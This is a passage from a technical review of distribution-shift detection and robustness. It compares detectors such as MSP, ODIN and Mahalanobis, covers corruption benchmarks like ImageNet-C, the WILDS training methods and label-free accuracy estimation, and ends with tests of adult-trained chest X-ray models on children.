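| Year 2010 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 54.0 |
| Year 2012 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 63.3 |
| Year 2014 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 76.8 |
| Brightness 0 | 93.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Brightness 0.8 | 50.2 | 48.9 | 53.3 |
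| Brightness 1.2 | 51.6 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| Brightness 2.0 | 62.5 | 87.1 | 85.8 |
| Brightness 4.0 | 83.4 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

No detector worked well on all three datasets. MSP and ODIN detected the faces of young children, while the Mahalanobis detector was close to chance at age 1. On reviews from 2014, the Mahalanobis detector did better than both. MSP's AUROC on those reviews was 38.9%, which is worse than guessing, because it scored the 2014 review as more ordinary than the 2005 review in about 61% of pairs. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 61.1% but ruin MSP on faces, so an operator would have to know in advance which case applied.

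Small shifts were almost undetectable. For ages 21 to 25, all the scores were between 46.8% and 53.8%. The Mahalanobis detector's scores for reviews stayed below 57% until 2011 and did not rise steadily with time, since its score for 2007 was higher than its score for 2010.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most shifted inputs. Park and colleagues also set each detector's threshold so that 95% of unshifted inputs passed. Random guessing would then flag 5% of shifted inputs. MSP flagged only 12.7% of the faces at age 1, despite an AUROC of 80.7%, and ODIN flagged 47.5%. The Mahalanobis detector flagged 25.8% of the 2014 reviews.

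ODIN's good results on the X-rays may depend on details of the setup. Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, repeated the brightness test with another ResNet18 that predicted sex from hand X-rays. ODIN and MSP scored nearly the same at every brightness level, and at a factor of 2.0 ODIN scored 65.6%, compared with 87.1% in the earlier test. One would expect this if the step $\varepsilon$ was very small or absent. The Mahalanobis detector again did well, scoring 81.6% at the same brightness.

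### Why each detector fails where it does

Park and colleagues attribute these differences to where the shifted inputs fall in the network's feature space. The training examples of each class form a cluster, and the decision boundary runs between the clusters. Confidence is low near the boundary and usually rises with distance from it.

| Position of the shifted inputs | Example | MSP and ODIN | Mahalanobis |
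|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1: near the boundary and near the training data | Younger faces | Detect | Fails |
| Category 2: far from the boundary and far from the training data | Later reviews | Fail | Detects |
| Category 3: near the boundary but far from the training data | Brighter or darker X-rays | Detect | Detects |

As the faces get younger, their features move into the space between the "male" and "female" clusters. The network becomes less confident, which MSP and ODIN detect. But the two clusters are close together, so an input between them is not far from either. Suppose one feature separates the classes, with centres at −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in each class. An input at 0 is only one standard deviation from each centre, and many ordinary inputs are at least that far from the centre of their own class. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, does not guarantee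 a wider gap between the clusters.

Later reviews are farther from the training data but also farther from the decision boundary, so the network is more confident about them. This may be because words that are useful for judging opinion made up a larger share of reviews as reviews got shorter. A short review full of such words may be easier to classify than a typical review from 2005, so a detector that relies on low confidence will miss the shift.

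Park and colleagues' categories leave out a fourth combination, inputs far from the boundary but near the training data, because they do not regard such inputs as shifted. But an input can be very different from the training data and still have similar features. Their appendix describes a classifier that tells apples from bananas by colour alone and so cannot recognise a fire engine as unusual. A red fire engine's features would be close to those of the apples and far from the boundary, and none of the three detectors would flag it.

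### A training loss that moves the classes apart

Confidence-based detectors can work only if shifted inputs move towards the decision boundary, and nothing forces them to do so. Park and colleagues therefore tried to improve the Mahalanobis detector by changing how the classifier trains. For two classes, and leaving out constant factors, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}-\lambda_1\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2}{\sqrt{D}}+\lambda_2\frac{D}{\sum_i\operatorname{Var}(z_i)}+\lambda_3\,\overline{C_{ij}^2}.$$

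Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $D$ is the number of features, $z_i$ is now the $i$-th feature, and $\overline{C_{ij}^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two different features. The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are positive.

The $\lambda_1$ term rewards distance between the class centres. In the one-feature example, moving the centres to −5 and 5 would put the midpoint five standard deviations from both, so the detector could easily flag an input there.

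On its own, however, this term led the network to separate the classes along very few directions and neglect the rest, like the fruit classifier that uses only colour. Park and colleagues measured this on the faces with a singular value decomposition, which shows how strongly the features vary along each direction. With ordinary training, the two largest singular values summed to 617 and all the others to 786. Adding the distance term changed these sums to 4,482 and 372.

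The other two terms counteract this collapse. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises features that hardly vary, and the $\lambda_3$ term penalises features that repeat each other's information. With all the terms, the sums were 2,961 and 513. Park and colleagues chose the weights without using shifted data.

The next table gives the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC after training with different parts of the loss.

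| Shifted group | Cross-entropy only | With $\lambda_1$ term | With $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ terms | With all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 56.8 | 50.1 |
| Ages 12–14 | 57.7 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 75.3 |
| Age 1 | 51.2 | 58.1 | 55.6 | 90.3 |
| Year 2014 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| Brightness 0.4 | 79.5 | 74.4 | 88.4 | 89.8 |
| Brightness 1.2 | 58.5 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 55.0 |
| Brightness 1.4 | 69.0 | 67.1 | 68.6 | 65.1 |
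| Brightness 1.6 | 76.9 | 75.4 | 78.5 | 75.5 |
| Brightness 2.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 87.0 |

The full loss raised the score at age 1 from 51.2% to 90.3%, about the same as ODIN's 90.7%, and kept the detector's good results on later reviews. Neither part of the loss raised the age 1 score much on its own. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, by 0.5 points for faces, 1.3 for reviews and 0.7 for X-rays.

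The new loss did worse than ordinary training on slightly brightened X-rays, by 3.5 points at a brightness factor of 1.2, 3.9 at 1.4 and 1.4 at 1.6. Scores varied by two to four points between training runs, so the difference at 1.6 could easily be chance. Park and colleagues did better on these images with a simpler change. They kept ordinary training but summed the Mahalanobis scores from all network layers, which gave an AUROC of 79.3% at a factor of 1.4, but only 65.8% on faces aged 1.

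### Limits of the design

The brightness test uses a synthetic corruption, so we can learn little from it about real changes of equipment. At a brightness factor of 0, all 400 images become the same black image, so an AUROC near 100% at that setting is no evidence that a detector would notice a new X-ray machine. *AdverX-Ray* (2025) offers a more natural alternative, a collection of X-rays taken with different imaging settings.

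A detector can do much better on artificially altered images than on unmodified images from other populations. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested a detector that uses a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how probable an input's features are. Its AUROC was 100% on brain scans with added noise or simulated patient movement, but 80.5% on unmodified scans of children and 60.1% on unmodified scans of patients in sub-Saharan Africa. Some artificial changes were also hard to detect, as the AUROC was only 61.6% on scans with reduced resolution.

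Predicting sex from hand X-rays is also a stand-in for the tasks that hospitals care about, and the prediction task influences which features a network learns. Dua and colleagues trained a second network to predict age from the same X-rays. At a brightness factor of 2.0, a Mahalanobis detector that finds clusters in the features without class labels scored 91.9% with the age network and 81.8% with the sex network. At 0.4, it scored 64.5% with the age network and 69.6% with the sex network, though this difference is within the variation between training runs.

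*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) found a stronger effect in fetal ultrasound images when it compared detectors built on networks trained for four different tasks. When image quality changed, networks trained to identify the scanner gave much better detection than those trained to identify the anatomical plane, the task doctors need. A detector's score on a sex classifier is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on a model trained to find fractures.

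The training group for faces is also unusually narrow. A commercial face classifier would normally train on people of many ages, and its features might represent a ten-year-old differently than the features of a network trained only on 26-year-olds would.

The most serious gap is that the benchmark does not show whether any of its shifts reduce accuracy. Park and colleagues report accuracy only on unshifted test data, in both the main text and the appendix. Low confidence on a one-year-old's face may mean only that a baby's sex is hard to tell from a photograph, and a network trained on babies would then be just as unsure. Later reviews may be easier to classify, and some other text models have lost only a little accuracy on later Amazon reviews, so the Mahalanobis detector might be flagging a quarter of the reviews from 2014 for no practical benefit.

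### Tests of detectors in 2025 and 2026

Later work has tested these detectors on more realistic imaging shifts. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on medical images. Some of its test sets keep the original labels and change only the imaging conditions. A network that recognises dividing cells receives slides from other scanners, and one that names surgical instruments receives video frames with smoke from the operation. A third, which identifies Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans, receives scans from a different scanner and scans of a different MRI type. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

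| Detector | Cells, other scanners | Surgery, smoke | Brain MRI, other scanner or scan type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.4 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| ODIN | 56.4 | 34.3 | 53.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 58.6 | 56.0 | 96.3 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.2 | 65.1 | 100.0 |

MSP fell below 50% on some shifts, as it had on the Amazon reviews. The Mahalanobis detector did better overall. It was not much better than chance at detecting cell images from new scanners when it used only the last hidden layer, but it detected them almost perfectly when it used all layers. Gutbrod and colleagues attribute this to the network's early layers, which respond to simple properties, such as edges and colours, that a new scanner tends to change.

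The all-layer scores depend on having shifted images in the validation data, because this version used them to learn how to weight the layers. It also did poorly on the smoke, which was often faint and away from the instruments. A network that only has to name instruments may hardly represent such smoke in its features. Park and colleagues excluded this situation from their categories.

A network's task can also make detection harder. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions and tested 40 detectors on images with marks, such as ink, that were absent from training. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though black ink would be expected to stand out more against the reddish lesions.

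The formula for the Mahalanobis score may explain why. The score gives less weight to directions in which the training features already vary a lot, so a large change along them adds little to the distance. Anthony and colleagues found that differences in the colour of the marks lay mostly along such directions. When they removed these directions from the features, the effect shrank for several detectors. They did not test foundation models, because those models' training data might have contained the test images, so the size of the effect in them is unknown.

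### Whether detection scores indicate harm

In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both detection and loss of performance, which the 2021 benchmark did not do. They used CT scans from 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer and split the scans by four real scanner settings, such as exposure time and slice thickness. Their networks predicted four outcomes, including death and spread of the cancer to distant parts of the body. The four settings and four outcomes gave 16 combinations, each with 100 ordinary and 100 shifted test patients.

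Performance, measured by the C-index (the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by risk), fell in all 16 combinations, by 0.001 to 0.299. Averaged over the four settings, MSP's AUROC ranged from 50% to 55% across outcomes, and ODIN's from 47% to 53%. These detectors assume that a model's outputs express confidence in a class, which is not true of a model that predicts risk over time. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a detector that compares a patient's predicted risk with the average in training. Its AUROC was somewhat higher, at 56% to 59%.

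Even this detector's scores were only weakly related to how much performance the models lost. For exposure time, it scored 62% on the model that predicts death, whose C-index fell by 0.04, and 65% on the model that predicts distant spread, whose C-index fell by 0.30. Across all 16 combinations, the correlation between detection and loss of performance was 0.26, or 0.05 when calculated from ranks. The correlation may be weak partly by chance. About one patient in eight had distant spread, so a test group of 100 would contain only about 12 such cases, too few for a precise C-index.

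A shift can also be easy to detect but reduce accuracy only slightly. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examined foundation models for tables of data, such as bank records. On four datasets where accuracy fell by less than about five points, MSP, the Mahalanobis detector and three other methods all detected the shift with an AUROC of at least 90%. By contrast, *MOOD* (2026) ran 264 tests on materials data and found that every detector with no shifted examples to learn from had a typical score within one point of chance.

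Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag shifts that leave the labels unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that in many applications a model should keep working under mild shifts, and that using its uncertainty as an alarm conflicts with that aim. On this view, a score near 50% for faces aged 25 is not a flaw, since a classifier trained on 26-year-olds ought to handle them. Gutbrod and colleagues favour detection in medicine, where training data are often too scarce for a model to become robust, so detecting a changed scanner may be more useful than hoping the model will cope. Park and colleagues take a position between the two. An alarm for unusual brightness lets a hospital adjust its X-ray machine, but an online image classifier that can't control its inputs in this way may do better to tolerate the change.

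For age and year, checking the record is often simpler than using any of these detectors. A patient's age, a review's date and a scanner's model are usually recorded, so a rule could flag every one-year-old without looking at the image. Anthony and colleagues make a related distinction in choosing their test cases, between shifts that can be found in the record, such as a new device or hospital, and those that can be found only in the image, such as an ink mark on the skin.

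## Studies of many models: whether corruption tests predict performance on natural shifts

To measure how well a model trained on adults' X-rays reads those of young children, someone has to collect and label X-rays of young children. Blurring or darkening X-rays that already have labels takes little work, so researchers have often tested models on these synthetic corruptions and hoped that the results would carry over to natural shifts. One way to check this is to score many models on both kinds of test and see whether the same ones do well.

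### How ImageNet-C measures robustness

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption benchmark, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. Three types are noise, four are blur, four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four are digital, such as pixelation. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered copies of the validation set.

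Some corruptions are harder than others, since fog hides objects more than extra brightness does. To allow for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the *corruption error* is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

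Suppose a model's error rates on the five levels of fog are 30, 35, 40, 45 and 60%, which sum to 210, and AlexNet's sum to 350. The model's corruption error for fog is then 210/350, or 60%. The model's overall score is the average of its corruption errors over all 15 types.

A model that makes fewer errors on clean images usually makes fewer on corrupted ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version, which first subtracts the clean error from each term. If the clean error is 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the relative figure for fog is $(210-5\times 24)/(350-5\times 44)=90/130\approx 69\%$. In their tests, ResNet-50 had an overall score of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%. On the relative measure, however, newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet, so they did better on corrupted images because they were better on all images.

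Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on ImageNet-C to indicate general gains in robustness because its corruptions were numerous and diverse. But the overall score weights all 15 types equally, however common each is in practice. The most severe level, severity 5, is also a doubtful test because some of its images may be unrecognisable. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's image representations, omits this level because the corruption often hides the object.

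### The comparison of 204 models

In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared models' robustness to synthetic and natural shifts. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, 38 kinds of corruption and several adversarial attacks. Of the models, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness and 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains.

For models trained without robustness techniques or extra data, accuracy on the original ImageNet test set closely predicted accuracy on shifted data. On the logit scale, a straight line explained nearly 100% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, although every model was less accurate on it than on the original. Straight-line fits explained 95% of the variation on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and 95%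 and 83% on two sets of video frames. Taori and colleagues suspect that the last fit was worse because that set's categories match ImageNet's poorly.

The relation was very different for ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. The shape of the relation therefore depends partly on how people chose the test images.

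Taori and colleagues then tested whether models that were unusually robust to synthetic changes were also unusually robust to natural ones. They excluded standard models and measured effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. The correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one explained about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

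No single corruption consistently predicted performance on natural shifts either. Brightness and Gaussian blur were among the better predictors for newly collected photographs, but training on brightened or blurred images did not make models much more robust to those photographs.

Some techniques based on altered images helped with one natural shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects, combining two of these techniques (DeepAugment and AugMix) gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

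More training data helped on several natural shifts, but not reliably. On ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected photographs, two models trained on extra data were among the most robust of the highly accurate models. One was pretrained on a billion Instagram images and had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. The other was trained with 300 million images from Google and had 1.1 points, but another network trained on the same 300 million images had −0.23. In the best case, extra data reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

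It is unclear why extra data helped. When Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet, from half down to 1/32 of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. Training on fewer classes did not change effective robustness either. They suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may play a role, or that more data may help only once a dataset is larger than ImageNet.

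### Whether a better selection of corruptions predicts more

Taori and colleagues had mainly tested averages over many corruptions, which left open whether better-chosen corruptions would be more predictive of performance on natural shifts. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) argued that they would in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They started with 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlaps, meaning how much training a network on one protects it against the other.

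Let $R^m_c$ be a network's accuracy on images with corruption $c$, divided by its accuracy on clean images. Network $m_1$ trains on corruption $c_1$, network $m_2$ on $c_2$, and network $0$ on clean images only. The overlap is

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

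If training on noise raises $R$ for noisy images from 0.4 to 0.8, and training on blur raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, blur training gives half the benefit of noise training on those images. If noise training gives 30% of the benefit of blur training on blurred images, the overlap is the average of the two fractions, 0.4.

Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is mixed. Across 21 models, accuracy losses from two corruptions in the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions in different categories.

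They then drew thousands of random selections. For each selection, they measured the correlation, across the 21 models, between the average loss of accuracy on that selection and the loss on five natural test sets.

| Categories included | Corruptions per category | Total corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
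| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Covering more categories raised the correlation, even when the number of corruptions stayed the same. Using more corruptions from each category also raised it, as did dividing them more evenly among the categories. With 12 corruptions from all six categories, the correlation was 0.740 for an even division and 0.680 for the most uneven one.

The largest balanced selections predicted natural robustness somewhat better than the existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay stable under small changes. The better of those two had an average correlation of 0.702. For ImageNetV2, however, the two older benchmarks predicted better, with correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 against an average of 0.785 for the new selections. Laugros and colleagues could not explain this. With 21 models, a correlation of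 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.89, so a different set of models might change the ranking.

These correlations are far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, largely because Laugros and colleagues correlate raw losses of accuracy, while Taori and colleagues use effective robustness, which first removes what ordinary accuracy predicts. Laugros and colleagues describe their models' ordinary accuracies as comparable, but the set includes ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, whose clean error rates Hendrycks and Dietterich put at 30.2% and 23.9%. If more accurate models lose less accuracy on both kinds of test, the losses will correlate even if robustness to corruptions has no separate effect on robustness to natural shifts.

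A corruption test is most convincing when the natural shift resembles the corruption. Laugros and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to synthetic blur strongly predicts robustness to real blur. A blur test may therefore be a reasonable check of how a model will handle images from a scanner that drifts out of focus, but none of the 40 corruptions imitates the anatomy of a younger patient.

### Models trained on images from the web

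Most of these models learned from about a million curated photographs in ImageNet. Many later models learn from hundreds of millions of web images. CLIP, for example, learns to match such images with their captions. Because web images are so varied, it is harder to know whether a test image is unlike the training data.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that noise, blur and compression are already common in LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images. A model trained on it may do well on ImageNet-C simply because it has seen similar images. They therefore designed six distortions that are rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Models that scored about the same on ImageNet-C often scored very differently on the new distortions.

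Li and colleagues also tested whether models made errors on the new images because the images were unfamiliar or because they were too hard. They trained one model on other images with the same distortions, much as in a test-to-test comparison. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so unfamiliarity caused more than half of its errors on each. Without this extra training, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions. This is good evidence that models can handle unfamiliar images, but these distortions are even less like the changes caused by a new scanner or a younger patient than those in ImageNet-C are.

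Natural tests can also overlap with web training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from LAION. A CLIP model trained only on these photographs averaged 22.0% accuracy on renditions, while one trained on 57 million random LAION images, which included renditions, averaged 40.7%. On photographs, the two models scored 36.9% and 37.6%. Nearly half of the second model's accuracy on renditions therefore depended on non-photographic images in its training data.

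The model trained only on photographs kept its effective robustness on other sets of photographs, such as ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. However, this robustness may result from how researchers measure it. The usual calculation treats a model's accuracy on ImageNet as its ordinary accuracy, but ImageNet is shifted data for a model trained on LAION. Such a model's accuracy on ImageNet may understate its accuracy on images like its own training data, which would make its expected accuracy on shifted data too low.

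*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) corrects for this by using ordinary test sets from all the training sources. With this correction, average effective robustness was 0.00 ± 0.52 points for LAION models and 0.77 ± 0.85 points for models trained on YFCC, another web collection. Web-trained models can still be more accurate on shifted photographs, but only by about as much as their accuracy on ordinary data predicts.

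Diverse training data can also improve accuracy on a type of image absent from training. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, 2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles and tested them on sketches. Accuracy was 19.5% after training on photographs alone and 30.1% after adding clip art, paintings and other styles but no sketches. Adding sketches of the tested objects as well raised accuracy to 44.3%, so the other styles provided less than half of the total gain.

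Adding a missing kind of image for only some objects can reduce accuracy on the others. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some objects and tested the model on sketches of others, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. The model may have learned that every sketch shows one of the objects it saw sketched in training. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the added sketches showed objects that were not possible answers in the test. A similar problem could arise if a hospital added children's X-rays showing only a few of the diseases the model must recognise.

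The finding that adversarial training rarely helps with natural shifts also seems to hold for CLIP. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary CLIP with a version trained to resist adversarial attacks on classification, segmentation and visual question answering with naturally difficult images. The adversarially trained version did worse in most cases.

### Training methods compared on WILDS

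Some training methods use the natural groups in the data, such as hospitals or cameras, instead of altering images. Koh and colleagues tested three of them on WILDS against ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all examples:

- CORAL penalises differences between groups in the means and covariances of a network's features.
- IRM penalises features for which the best final layer would differ from group to group.
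- Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

The table gives scores on the shifted test data. They are percentages except for wealth, where the score is a correlation.

| Task | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
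| Molecules | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| Toxic comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellite images | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth from satellite images | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon reviews | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Computer code | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Ordinary training had the best score on eight of the ten tasks. CORAL's lead of 1.8 points on camera traps is small, since scores for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.3 between runs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already found that, on seven other image datasets, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as methods designed for unseen domains.

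The clear exception was CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments. It groups comments by the demographic identities they mention, and the score is the accuracy on the worst group. That group was a small part of the training data, so Group DRO could improve the score by giving the group more weight. CORAL and IRM also improved the score, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to the code for these methods, which sampled the small group more often. Even with Group DRO, accuracy on the worst group was 70.0%, while ordinary training averaged 92.2% over all comments.

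CivilComments is also the only pure subpopulation shift in WILDS. The other tasks involve unseen domains, which have no training examples to reweight. A hospital might therefore gain from giving children's X-rays more weight if its training data include a few, but it could not expect much from these three methods if the data include none.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Even if no training method prevents the loss of accuracy, operators could limit the harm if they knew when to expect it. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods that try to predict a model's performance on unlabelled shifted data, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets.

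One of the simplest methods, ATC, predicts accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its labelled validation images. ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed. If 75% of the new images exceed it, ATC predicts 75% accuracy. Another method, Agreement, predicts accuracy from how often different models give the same answers.

Yu and colleagues scored each method by the rank correlation between its predictions and the models' true accuracies. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if this correlation was above 0.7.

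| Test data | Shift | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Synthetic corruptions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 2 |
| NICO++ | New backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images | Later years and different regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
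| Amazon reviews | New reviewers | 0.75 | 0.81 | 3 |
| Camera traps | New cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that the methods work on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. Nine methods worked on the natural images of NICO++, but only two worked on the corrupted images of TinyImageNet-C. For ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C, they used only severity 5. The one method they tested at every level did worse as severity rose, so performance might have been easier to predict under milder versions of the same corruptions.

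The kind of natural shift seems to matter more. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because its new backgrounds change the inputs but hardly change the relation between inputs and labels. The methods did worst when a model had learned a misleading association. In a dataset of celebrity faces, for example, most blond people in the training data were women. Models therefore predicted with high confidence that blond men were not blond, an error that a method based on confidence cannot detect.

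The medical results are the most discouraging. On tissue slides from a new hospital, Agreement tended to rank worse models above better ones. The X-ray test was unusual, however, because every patient in it was ill. Accuracy on that test is the share of patients a model labels ill, so a model that labeled everyone ill would get a perfect score.

Performance estimates can also be inaccurate even when the ranking is good. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the error of such estimates. Its method combines a model's predictions with those of a foundation model, such as CLIP, and estimates performance from how well the original model agrees with the combination. Across 18 test sets, its estimates were wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next best method.

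Labelling a few cases can estimate accuracy as well as a label-free method. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 25 randomly chosen labelled cases is also wrong by about 6.4 percentage points on average, and one from 100 cases by about 3.2. Label-free methods are therefore most useful where even a few dozen labels are hard to get, for instance when a diagnosis takes years to confirm.

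### From many models to one deployed system

Most of these studies compare models on fixed test data, whereas an operator usually has one model and data that change from month to month. Suppose a method predicts accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85% for three models whose true accuracies are 75%, 70% and 65%. Its rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is 20 points too high. The method would help someone choose among the three models but not decide whether any of them is safe to use.

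The linear relation found by Taori and colleagues is also useful mainly for choosing a model. If it holds for a new shift, the candidate with the highest accuracy on ordinary test data is probably the best choice. Estimating how much accuracy a model would lose requires fitting the line for that shift, which takes many models and a labelled set of shifted data, and anyone with such a set could test the deployed model on it directly.

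Models from the same training procedure can also differ in accuracy. On tissue slides from a new hospital, Koh and colleagues' ordinary models averaged 70.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs. Two hospitals using models from different runs could easily get accuracies ten points apart.

A deployed system may face several shifts at once, and their combined effect can differ from the effect of each alone. In the WILDS satellite images, accuracy differed between world regions only when Koh and colleagues also tested on later years. A test that varies one image property at a time would miss such an interaction.

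## Tests of adult-trained systems on children and other age groups

In 2022, only 6 of the 196 radiology AI tools approved in the United States were specifically for paediatric use, according to *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Doctors who treat children may therefore have only adult software to choose from. Researchers test how well this software works for children by running it on paediatric images without retraining it.

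### The 2026 chest X-ray benchmark

In October 2026, Inácio and colleagues compared two conventional networks (DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and six foundation models. They trained all eight on 11,894 adult X-rays from the VinDr-CXR collection, then tested them on 3,000 other adult X-rays and 1,397 children's X-rays from the PediCXR collection. The models assessed each image for five labels: no finding, pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour and other diseases.

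Inácio and colleagues adapted each model at three depths. Linear probing trains only a new final layer on top of the pretrained network. Partial fine-tuning also trains the network's last block of layers, and full fine-tuning trains every layer. The table gives macro-AUROC in per cent, first for adults and then for children, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Linear probing | Partial fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
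|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 92.3 / 79.2 | 92.4 / 79.8 | 93.2 / 78.8 |
| MedCLIP | 92.0 / 79.3 | 91.8 / 76.8 | 92.4 / 76.5 |
| BiomedCLIP | 85.4 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 74.3 | 86.0 / 71.8 |
| DINOv2 | 83.4 / 57.2 | 87.3 / 73.4 | 84.7 / 71.1 |
| CLIP | 73.2 / 53.0 | 72.5 / 50.7 | 81.7 / 68.5 |
| BioViL-T | 80.7 / 39.2 | 85.8 / 58.3 | 87.9 / 68.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.6 / 56.1 | 81.4 / 63.1 | 88.4 / 66.4 |
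| EfficientNet-B0 | 74.4 / 46.8 | 76.4 / 50.4 | 75.4 / 50.8 |
| Average | 82.4 / 60.7 | 84.2 / 65.8 | 86.2 / 69.0 |

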